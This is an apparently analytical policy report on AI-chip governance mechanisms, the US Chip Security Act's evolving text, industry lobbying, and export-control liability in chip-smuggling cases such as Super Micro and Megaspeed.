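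Blaze's attack is still a warning to regulators. He could make as many guesses as he liked because he had the chip, as a smuggler would. Guessing would not work against a modern digital signature, so the smuggler would have to extract the signing key from the hardware. If that succeeded, the check would fail to catch smugglers, but honest customers would be as secure as before.

A central record of who has how many chips, and where, would still interest spies and thieves. The Action Fund responds that chip companies would hold this information and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would limit government surveillance but wouldn't protect the information from someone who broke into the company.

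### Which governance features the argument reaches

Reber's security argument depends mostly on whether a feature can stop the chip.

| Feature | Can it stop the chip? | How far the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | No | Hardly at all, and Nvidia already offers it |
| Location check by firmware update | No | Only to the added code and to buyers' trust |
| Metering | No | Somewhat, since it may need permanent circuits and shows how much work a customer does |
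| Geofencing | Yes, in a forbidden place | Mostly |
| Expiring licence | Yes, unless someone renews it | Almost fully |
| Remote disabling | Yes, on command | Fully |

A geofenced chip restricts itself based on its location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes this from a design in which an outside authority learns the chip's location and decides what to do. A geofenced chip needs no shutdown command, but an attacker who could fake or block its location signal might be able to stop it in a legal data centre.

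*5G CATS* (2026) proposes a dedicated chip that would limit where an accelerator could be and act against one that broke the rules. The paper criticises ping-based checks and Nvidia's own monitoring because they only produce a report and leave enforcement to exporters, regulators or inspectors. Anyone who shares Reber's fear of remote shutdown would see that limitation as the main advantage of these methods.

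An expiring licence may be an even clearer single point of failure than a kill switch. An attacker has to send a command to misuse a kill switch, but could disable licensed chips just by keeping the renewal server offline until the licences ran out. An accident at the licensing authority could have the same result. Long licences and spare servers would reduce this danger, but long licences would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

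### Does a location check need a kill switch?

The Action Fund's main reply to Nvidia is that a ping-based location check cannot change a chip's performance or turn it off. This is correct, and it answers most of Reber's post.

Other parts of the Action Fund's reply are weaker. It quotes Nvidia as conceding that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits the word "optional", which comes directly before "software features" in Reber's post. Nvidia's full statement does not cover a compulsory check, and if the operator controlled such a check, a smuggler could switch it off.

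The Action Fund also claims that the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing. A vendor could still build one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later. Foster already plans to propose a similar requirement next year. His bill would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A foreign buyer might reasonably see the location check as a first step toward such controls.

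Opponents can also argue that any compulsory reporting channel adds to the attack surface, the connections and code that an attacker can try to exploit. A location check needs a program that accepts a message from outside and passes it to the part of the chip that holds the key, and a bug in that program could be serious. The Action Fund answers that the check would use the secure channels that remote attestation already uses and would add no new hardware vulnerabilities, but the check could still add software vulnerabilities. Operators who don't use attestation today would also have to open a new connection.

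Still, the program would need to do very little beyond relaying a random number and its signature, and it would not need to accept any other instruction. The Decoder reports that software experts have told Reuters location verification is possible without compromising a chip's security. Operators with isolated networks might avoid the channel, because the act as drafted would also accept facility inspections or company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The program does add risk, but the addition looks small next to the risk operators already take when they install Nvidia's firmware updates. Letting outside researchers examine the code would be a better response to that risk than rejecting location checks.

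### Trust among buyers outside China

Transformer suggests that Nvidia treats backdoors and tracking as the same problem, because either could make overseas customers lose trust in the company. Opponents of the Chip Security Act also argue that a tracking requirement could drive foreign governments towards Huawei, which would defeat the aim of keeping the world on American technology.

The evidence for this is thin. Reber names no customer in Europe, the Gulf or Asia that has cancelled an order or asked for different terms because it feared US control. The Action Fund quotes a trade group's warning that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive, but the quotation includes no figures. The Action Fund's own prediction, that allies will stay with American chips because verification makes supply more reliable, is also untested. Europe's rejection of key escrow in 1997 shows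 that allies can refuse American security technology, but key escrow could have exposed private messages, which a location check couldn't do.

Nvidia's own monitoring software, which can show which country a chip is in, gives limited evidence of whether customers will accept location tracking. Using it was optional until November 2026, when Nvidia made it compulsory for some foreign cloud providers. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, Nvidia said in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. So some customers will accept a tool that can reveal location, at least when it also helps them run their machines. But 100,000 is not many for Nvidia, as IDC counted 678,000 of its accelerators shipped in China alone in half a year. The low number could reflect distrust, or just a new product that many operators didn't need. It also doesn't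 show how many of those GPUs are outside the United States.

Buyers in South-East Asia also have to weigh tracking against not getting the chips at all. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Buyers there might welcome a location check if it led to an export licence, though the Chip Security Act wouldn't guarantee one. The restrictions also give them a reason to distrust American suppliers that is unrelated to the chips' features.

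Buyers who distrust American chips have fewer alternatives now than in the 1990s. In June 1993, two months after the government announced Clipper, an American software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones. Today, American companies design nearly all of the AI computing power that the main designers ship. If Nvidia alone added a location check, a customer who disliked it could go to AMD. If the law required one in every exported American accelerator, the main alternative would be Huawei, which has few chips to spare for buyers outside China. The risk to Nvidia's reputation is therefore a better argument against Nvidia adding the feature alone than against a rule that also binds its American competitors.

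## The Chip Security Act and the positions of AMD, Intel and the trade associations

The Chip Security Act would apply to every American accelerator designer at once. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every exported accelerator. The version that House members prepared in June 2026 for the annual defence bill gives the department a year and would let it accept inspections or signed statements instead.

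### The bill as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) a week later with Foster and six other members. Four of the eight House sponsors were Democrats.

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require covered chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, provided the technique was already feasible when the act became law, so a firmware update would probably be enough.

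Companies with an export licence also had to tell BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering.

The bill also gave the Commerce and Defense Departments a year to study features beyond location, including ways to check what work a chip was doing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The first resembles metering, and the second could include a kill switch. If Commerce judged any of these features appropriate, it had to require them within another two years, and the bill had no waiver.

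### How the text changed

Most of the concessions to industry appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July. It extended the deadline to a year and added audits and company certifications to the list of security mechanisms. It dropped the studies of workload checks and of changing how stolen chips function. It also added a waiver and the clause about kill switches that the Action Fund later cited. But the main duty still called for mechanisms that "implement location verification", which fits poorly with a list that includes audits.

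Six weeks later, Huizenga's draft amendment to that year's defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The measure did not become law that year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version of the bill on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42–0, according to Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, possibly because the committee approved the bill by voice before recording each member's vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

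*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses of the committee's version. The table compares them with the original bill and with the amendment Huizenga offered in June for the next defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Verify the chip's location | Verify whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern | Same as March, so far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
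| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible method that verifies location | Audits, pings or other options | Audits, attestations, pings or other options |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory | Compulsory | Commerce decides |
| Further features | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce decides | Commerce decides |

The March version required a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement, but the June version says only that the rule "may include" one. The March version also required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version instead ties that duty to a report that Commerce must first write for Congress, so the rule could be weak if the report recommended weak measures.

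Some changes made the bill tougher. Under the original, a company had to report only if it had credible information about a problem, so a company that never looked for problems would have had little to report. The 2026 versions require a report when the mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. That could cover a chip that stops responding. The new trigger is narrower in one respect, since it covers only diversion to destinations of concern, meaning countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce names. The original covered a chip in any unauthorised location, even if it had only moved from Malaysia to Singapore.

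The June version also lets Commerce demand information from more companies. The original let the department record each exported chip's location and user, and require licence holders to supply those details. The June version extends that power to cover anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips, so Nvidia could have to answer questions about chips that a server maker had exported. Commerce doesn't have to keep the record, but Rehman thinks it should, partly because the record could later help to verify a treaty.

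### Is location verification compulsory?

It was compulsory in the original bill. In the 2026 versions, Commerce has to require some way of checking for illegal diversion, but that need not be a technical location check. The June version lists these options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
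- location checks that measure signal delay from a trusted landmark server;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce can set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could require delay measurements from small cloud companies in South-East Asia but accept attestations from Microsoft. The act would therefore allow, but not require, Commerce to make technical location verification compulsory.

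Some press accounts miss this distinction. Asianet Newsable's *US House Panel Passes Chip Security Act to Curb Semiconductor Smuggling* describes the March version as mandating location verification. The article drew on a release from the House select committee on China, whose chairman, John Moolenaar, also described the bill as "implementing location verification". Eastland is closer to the text in describing a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The disagreement is partly over wording, since someone counting chips in a data centre is also checking their location. But the difference matters a lot to chipmakers, because an inspector can count chips that have no governance features.

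Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. An operator that had sold its chips to a smuggler might borrow others to fill the racks before an inspector arrived. Serial number checks and unannounced visits would make this harder, and Commerce could require both in its rule.

Attestations would probably suit the hyperscalers best. A US-headquartered company has to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips and supervises their repair and disposal. Amazon or Microsoft could plausibly do that for its own data centres abroad, so some of Nvidia's largest customers might comply without any change to Nvidia's chips.

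### Deadlines, exemptions and the waiver

Under the June version, Commerce must report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the act became law on 20 December 2026, those deadlines would fall in mid-July, mid-September and December 2027. Commerce would have about three months to collect comments on its proposal and finish the rule, which is little time given that the industry calls the method untested.

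Stronger features could take much longer, because Commerce would have until December 2028 to assess them and then another two years to require any it wanted. Rehman considers these delays far too long given how fast AI is advancing. The original schedule was a year shorter, and its 180-day deadline for the basic check roughly matched the most optimistic estimate of how quickly a firmware update could reach customers. Extending that deadline did not necessarily weaken the eventual check.

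The rules would not apply to chips in the United States. Abroad, they would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so an accelerator that stayed with its existing user would apparently need no new mechanism. The June version also excludes ordinary central processors (CPUs), network switches and chips not designed or marketed for data centres. TSMC and other manufacturers would be exempt from the chip-security requirements unless they also designed the chip.

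The text also specifies that the act does not mandate location checks that require physical changes to hardware. The July 2025 draft had excluded "hardware-based" checks, which might have ruled out a firmware update that used a key already built into the chip. The later wording leaves more room for that method.

Commerce could waive the requirements only after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and concluding that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security. It would also have to find that its existing export-control powers have not dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the rule. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, up from seven in the 2025 drafts, and a detailed quantitative analysis. If Nvidia sought a waiver on the grounds that tracking was driving customers to Huawei, Commerce would have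 to support that claim with numbers.

### The 2026 defence bill

Supporters wanted to attach the act to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress passes that bill every year. By November 2026, the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The White House had worked with lawmakers on parts of the package but had not endorsed it.

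The AI Overwatch Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren sponsor, deals with sales to China that the government might otherwise allow. It includes a ban on Blackwell-class chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The White House helped to write the limits on remote use. An amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) shows that in June Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, had also proposed a statutory licence requirement for chip exports to countries of concern.

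The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives its full title as the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. The act would have the United States negotiate with its allies over sales of these machines to China, and then impose controls on foreign companies. The main targets include ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Negotiators softened one part, so these companies could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

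Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include all three measures in the defence bill, as House and Senate leaders already had. The final text was not yet public and both chambers still had to pass the bill, but her sources said that the text could appear within days and that the measures had changed little in the negotiations. The June version is therefore a good guide to the likely Chip Security Act, though the final wording could differ on small but important points, such as whether companies "shall" or "may" be required to report.

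### Nvidia and the industry group

Eastland writes that Nvidia and other members of an industry group had publicly objected to chip tracking, partly on the grounds that it was untested and possibly infeasible. According to the 2026 Newsroom America report, however, Nvidia had privately told a lawmaker that it could be done.

These positions could be consistent. Nvidia may have been able to track its own chips when other members of the group could not, or it may have been describing a less secure method than the group had in mind. Still, Nvidia has most of the market, and it could mislead Congress by letting the group's doubts be taken as its own. After Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, it was harder to argue that tracking was infeasible.

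Nvidia has also lobbied against limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, according to a report by The Information cited in The Korea Times. A location check would not stop that use, because the chip would be in the location its licence specifies. Nvidia could therefore accept location verification and still have strong commercial reasons to oppose the rest of the package.

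### AMD and Intel

The industry group's doubts are not good evidence of AMD's or Intel's positions. Eastland names only Nvidia among the group's members, and an association's statement doesn't show how strongly each member agrees with it. The bill gives a better idea of what the two companies have at stake.

The Chip Security Act would cover AMD's data-centre GPUs and any comparable accelerator from Intel. But the June exemptions exclude both companies' ordinary CPUs, which are central to Intel's business and an important part of AMD's. Intel also manufactures chips, and it would be responsible for accelerators it designed but not for those it only made for another company.

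The direct cost of location checks would be small even for AMD. On the highest estimate, a network of landmark servers would cost less than 0.04% of its annual data-centre revenue. Engineering could be a bigger problem for a vendor whose existing chips lacked a suitable cryptographic key. That vendor would have good reason to want audits and attestations accepted as alternative methods.

AMD and Intel have several reasons to let an association speak for them. Nvidia has the most accelerator sales at risk and so the strongest incentive to lobby, and smaller vendors would also benefit from any changes it won. Speaking through a group also attracts less attention. Beijing summoned Nvidia over features that the company said did not exist, and an American vendor that openly endorsed tracking might face a harsher response. Open opposition could irritate members of Congress, who also decide on subsidies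 and export rules that affect these companies.

Associations also have drawbacks for their members. An association needs a position that most members can accept, so it tends to issue general warnings rather than a detailed proposal. AMD, for example, might rather have a compulsory check for everyone than see Nvidia's software become the standard that regulators expect, but it would find that hard to argue through a group that also represents Nvidia.

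### Outside groups

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* opposes the bill, comparing its proposed mechanisms to the Clipper chip and arguing that location verification would be unreliable and ineffective at scale. It misdescribes the flaw that Blaze found in Clipper, much as Reber does. The reliability objection is more useful, because a large system would receive many slow replies that didn't show where a chip was. But this objection applies less to the 2026 versions of the bill, under which Commerce could use audits where measurements worked badly.

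FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, endorsed the bill the day before the committee vote, arguing that it would make export controls more effective. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports it because of the dangers of advanced AI. Support from both groups helps to explain the bill's bipartisan appeal, although neither would have to build or operate the system.

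Companies that sell location checks would benefit directly. GeoComply, for example, whose software confirms where online gamblers are, could find new customers. That commercial interest would be a reason to test its claims about the technology carefully, as Nvidia's warnings should be tested because of its interest in sales.

### How much did lobbying cost?

Banks told Huang at a Senate hearing in December that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight one of his bills, the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. The figure does not cover lobbying on the Chip Security Act, and because it comes from the GAIN AI Act's sponsor, it is weaker evidence than a lobbying disclosure.

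Lobbying disclosures can show who lobbied on the Chip Security Act and whether their total spending rose, but not exactly how much they spent on the act. American companies and associations report their lobbying costs every quarter and name the bills they worked on, but they do not have to divide the total among those bills. An association's filing also does not show how much of its effort each member wanted to spend on one issue.

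If Banks's figure of $5 million is right, the campaign cost about 0.002% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia could easily afford a similar campaign against any bill that threatened its sales, though it might not persuade lawmakers.

### Did opposition soften the bill?

Industry influenced the text. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credits both "industry feedback" and technical help from the Trump administration. Several changes also match what chipmakers would want, especially the longer deadlines and the option to use audits. Rehman assumes the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chipmakers' group, was largely responsible for the delays, but offers no evidence and says the post is not deeply researched.

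Nvidia's public campaign against kill switches cannot explain the most important early concessions. The July 2025 draft already had the kill-switch clause and no longer called for a study of changing how stolen chips function. That draft came 16 days before China summoned Nvidia and three weeks before Reber's post. Nvidia or others may have raised the same objections privately. The sponsors may also have decided on their own that a simpler bill would be easier to pass.

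The administration had its own interests, since Commerce would have to write and enforce the rule. Letting Commerce choose the method and decide whether companies must report helps an understaffed BIS as well as the chipmakers. It also gives the industry another chance to weaken the requirements after the act passes. The June version requires extensive consultation with companies, and Commerce could end up with a rule that relies mostly on paperwork.

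Opposition had much less effect on whether the bill advanced. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. A year later, the Chip Security Act survived the same stage of negotiations almost unchanged. Nvidia's standing in Washington had fallen after Huang's brief resignation in November and new questions about its compliance with export controls. By then, the Chip Security Act already included much of what chipmakers might have demanded in exchange for accepting it.

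## Legal liability when chips are diverted

The Chip Security Act would require checks for diversion, whereas liability under existing export law depends much more on what a company already knows. This gives a chipmaker a reason to think carefully before building a location check, since the check could give it knowledge that exposes it to liability.

### What counts as knowledge

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, forbid a company to go ahead with a transaction if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning them.

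Carelessness alone does not meet this standard. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test, which might have covered companies that merely should have known what was happening, but the definition still has its old wording.

Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a company can rely on what the customer says, with no duty to verify it, if nothing about the sale looks suspicious. The company has to ask about any "red flag", such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. If the answers don't resolve the problem, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS.

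BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists extra red flags for AI chips. They include a customer that received no advanced chips before controls began in October 2022, an unknown installation address, and a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling. The guidance describes site visits or independent audits as good practice and recommends extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough to power several thousand H100s.

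Two other parts of the supplement are relevant to tracking. An employee's knowledge can count as the company's knowledge. A company also must not "self-blind" by cutting off information that reaches it in the normal course of business, for example by telling salespeople to discourage customers from discussing where the goods are going. Such a policy does not protect the company and usually increases the penalty.

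### Penalties on paper and in practice

The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Adjustments for inflation had raised the first figure to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*, but for a large order of accelerators, twice the transaction value is the higher limit. An illegal sale worth $500 million could therefore bring a civil penalty of up to $1 billion, even if the violation was not wilful.

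The maximum criminal penalty is a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. A convicted company also forfeits the proceeds, which would usually cost it far more than the fine.

BIS can also stop a company from exporting by issuing a temporary denial order, which can last up to 180 days, without hearing from the company first. Other businesses are barred from taking part in exports with a company under such an order. An order against Nvidia would severely harm the company, which sells worldwide, but it would also badly disrupt the American AI industry, so the threat is not very credible against a supplier that large.

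Even the maximum civil penalty, twice the transaction's value, may not deter a very profitable company. If a vendor makes 60 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, the expected penalty exceeds the profit only if the chance of paying the two-dollar maximum is above 30%. The chance must be higher still if the vendor expects to settle for less.

Settlements have been small next to Nvidia's sales. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay $140 million over exports to China. Nvidia now takes in that much in less than three hours. The case still matters because, according to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), the BIS part of the settlement was based on what the exporter had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability, and not just on what it actually knew.

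That was a change for BIS, which a December 2024 Senate report had criticised for never imposing significant penalties on companies that knew a violation was highly probable. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High Probability Knowledge Standard* (2025) describes a smaller case against the chipmaker Alpha and Omega. The case didn't rest on the high probability standard, but BIS included the wording in its order. Michael Huneke, an export lawyer, thought BIS might be previewing its next case. The Cadence settlement came less than two weeks after the article.

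### Why a vendor might prefer not to look

If a cloud company in Malaysia buys chips in a sale that raises no red flags and then secretly moves them to China, investigators will struggle to blame the vendor.

If 200 of the chips stop responding to a location check, the vendor has to ask why. Without a good explanation from the customer, selling it more chips becomes legally risky, and so does repairing the ones it has, because the statute also forbids servicing goods with knowledge of a violation. The vendor may lose a good customer. The check also creates a record that investigators can subpoena, and the vendor's engineers could report the same information to the government, especially if Congress offered awards to whistleblowers.

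Most chips that stopped responding would have innocent explanations, such as maintenance or a bad connection. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed a check on a given day, the vendor would have 1,000 failures to sort through. If it dismissed nearly all of them as network faults, it might later have to explain why it dismissed the few that involved diverted chips.

The duty is heavier for a company that has made statements to the Commerce Department about an export licence. It must immediately notify the department in writing when it receives information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed. A location reading that shows a licensed chip in the wrong country would probably qualify. This standard resembles the reasonable-person test that BIS left out of its general definition of knowledge.

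### When ignorance stops helping

| What the vendor has | What BIS probably expects |
|---|---|
| No location data and no red flags | It can rely on the customer's word |
| No location data, but a red flag | It asks questions, and drops the sale or goes to BIS if the answers are poor |
| Data suggesting that chips have moved | It resolves the question before selling or servicing any more |
| Location data that it deliberately ignores | It has probably blinded itself, which can increase the penalty |

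The guidance's ban on self-blinding covers information that already reaches a company, and nothing in the guidance extends it to a company that declines to develop a tracking feature. A vendor that stops collecting location data, or hides the data from its own compliance staff, is in a much worse legal position. A cautious company may therefore avoid even a trial of tracking, because never starting is fairly safe and stopping later is risky.

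A vendor has less reason to avoid knowing where its chips are once it sees red flags about a customer, because it then has to inquire. A signed form will look like a feeble inquiry if the vendor could have checked the chips' locations. A vendor with good location records can also show why it believed a customer, and the statute allows BIS to reduce a civil penalty for a company that cooperates in disclosing a violation.

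Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* goes further, arguing that Nvidia must have known about diversion because it has said that data from its GPUs can help it estimate where they are. This is incomplete as a legal argument, because being able to find something out is different from being aware that it is highly probable, and a smuggler need not run Nvidia's software. But the argument gets stronger with each suspicious customer whose chips Nvidia could have checked and didn't.

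### The Super Micro indictment

Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the company with conspiring to divert its servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in South-East Asia ordered the servers as though for its own use, then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

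That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The only sum that the Justice Department specifically says went to China is at least $510 million, within a few weeks in April and May 2025, though press reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang tried to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the customer would appear to have room for all the servers it was buying.

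The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers for auditors to count. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. A cryptographic check would have been much harder to fool, because a dummy with no working GPU cannot sign anything. But a real server still in its box can't respond to a location check either, so the check would have helped only if the customer had been required to switch the servers on.

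Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says that the three men deceived it. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that an investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who has left the company. If the allegations against him are true, BIS might try to attribute his knowledge to Super Micro, though the company could reply that he was hiding the scheme from the people responsible for stopping it.

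Nvidia, which supplied the chips inside the servers, was further removed from the diversion. Prosecutors have not accused it either, and it denies having known about the diversion. Senators Banks and Warren disputed this denial in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, asking him to pause or reconsider Nvidia's export licences for China and for intermediaries in South-East Asia. They called some of the company's earlier assurances about diversion "materially false or misleading". Huang had told lawmakers in 2025 that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves carefully.

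### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which credits the figure to Bloomberg's review of trade records. Renting out chips in South-East Asia is different from smuggling them to China. Under the May 2025 guidance, a supplier might need a licence if it knew the customer would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

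US officials also suspect smuggling. They opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025.

Huang has given a different reason for that decision. He told senators that Nvidia had tried to inspect its chips at Megaspeed, but that Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. He said Nvidia began "at some point" to suspect that Megaspeed was keeping some of the boxes from its inspectors, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped the sales.

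Both explanations may be true. But a request from federal investigators is about as clear a red flag as a company can get, so the decision to stop in June 2025 is weak evidence of how vigilant Nvidia was before then. The legal question is what Nvidia knew when it made the earlier sales. If every Megaspeed purchase involved a violation by Nvidia, which nobody has established, the maximum civil penalty would be about $9.2 billion, or 8% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter.

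The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Suppliers now need a licence, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will normally refuse. The stated reason was a "significant risk" that the listed companies were, or would become, involved in diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). BIS can make that judgement without proving that anyone has smuggled a chip. It also listed six other companies, including an Alibaba unit in Singapore. Alibaba called this a mistake, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

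Some experts doubt the listing does much. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, points out that Commerce left out a provision covering foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced accelerators wherever they come from. This seems right for the top chips, but neither rule recovers the ones Megaspeed already has.

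The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed but had not charged the company when Commerce blacklisted it. The department has also subpoenaed Nvidia in its smuggling investigations. An unnamed source in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) says that Nvidia is cooperating and that investigators do not see it as a target.

### Huang's testimony

Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a buyer further down the supply chain, "our customers' customers' customer", and said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating.

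Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. She said in her opening statement that some of them had reportedly turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her allegation is based on press reports, and Huang's concession about smuggling in general doesn't confirm it.

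Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips, or sold restricted ones to customers it believed were diverting them. Even if true, his denial doesn't settle the legal question, because a company can have "knowledge" of diversion without being certain of it. The refused inspections could bear on what Nvidia knew. Any sales it made after it got the impression that Megaspeed was hiding boxes would be harder to defend than earlier ones, and Huang's phrase "at some point" leaves the date open. He also said that data centres often keep chips boxed for weeks or months, which would be an innocent reason for finding them uninstalled.

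Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" two days after a closed interview. The phrase resembles the legal standard, but a politician's remark is not a legal finding. Lawmakers' accounts of who ran compliance may be more damaging. They said that Huang had described Teter as responsible, and that Teter told them he was not. BIS warns that a company may be blinding itself if it has no clear way to get warnings to responsible senior officials.

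Nvidia has since made it harder for itself to claim ignorance. Its board announced an export compliance committee in November, and the company's new tracking requirement for some foreign cloud providers will give it information it must act on.

### When the feature itself causes damage

A governance feature could also expose a chipmaker to claims from honest customers. A location check can't disable a chip, so the most likely harm is from a false alarm, in which the vendor mistakes a slow connection for diversion and withholds a delivery or reports the customer to BIS. A faulty geofence or expiring licence could shut down a whole data centre, and a fault in a shared licensing system could stop many clusters at once. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour per accelerator, a cluster of 10,000 would lose $720,000 in revenue for each day it was shut down.

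In the United States, the sales contract would decide most of these disputes. Technology vendors usually cap their liability and exclude lost profits. When a defective product has caused a business only financial loss, many courts also bar it from suing in negligence or product liability, leaving it with the remedies in the contract. A neocloud might therefore recover very little. A hyperscaler has the bargaining power to demand better terms, and might do so if Nvidia wanted to put a shutdown function in its chips. The law treats injuries differently, but an accelerator that stops working in a data centre is unlikely to cause many.

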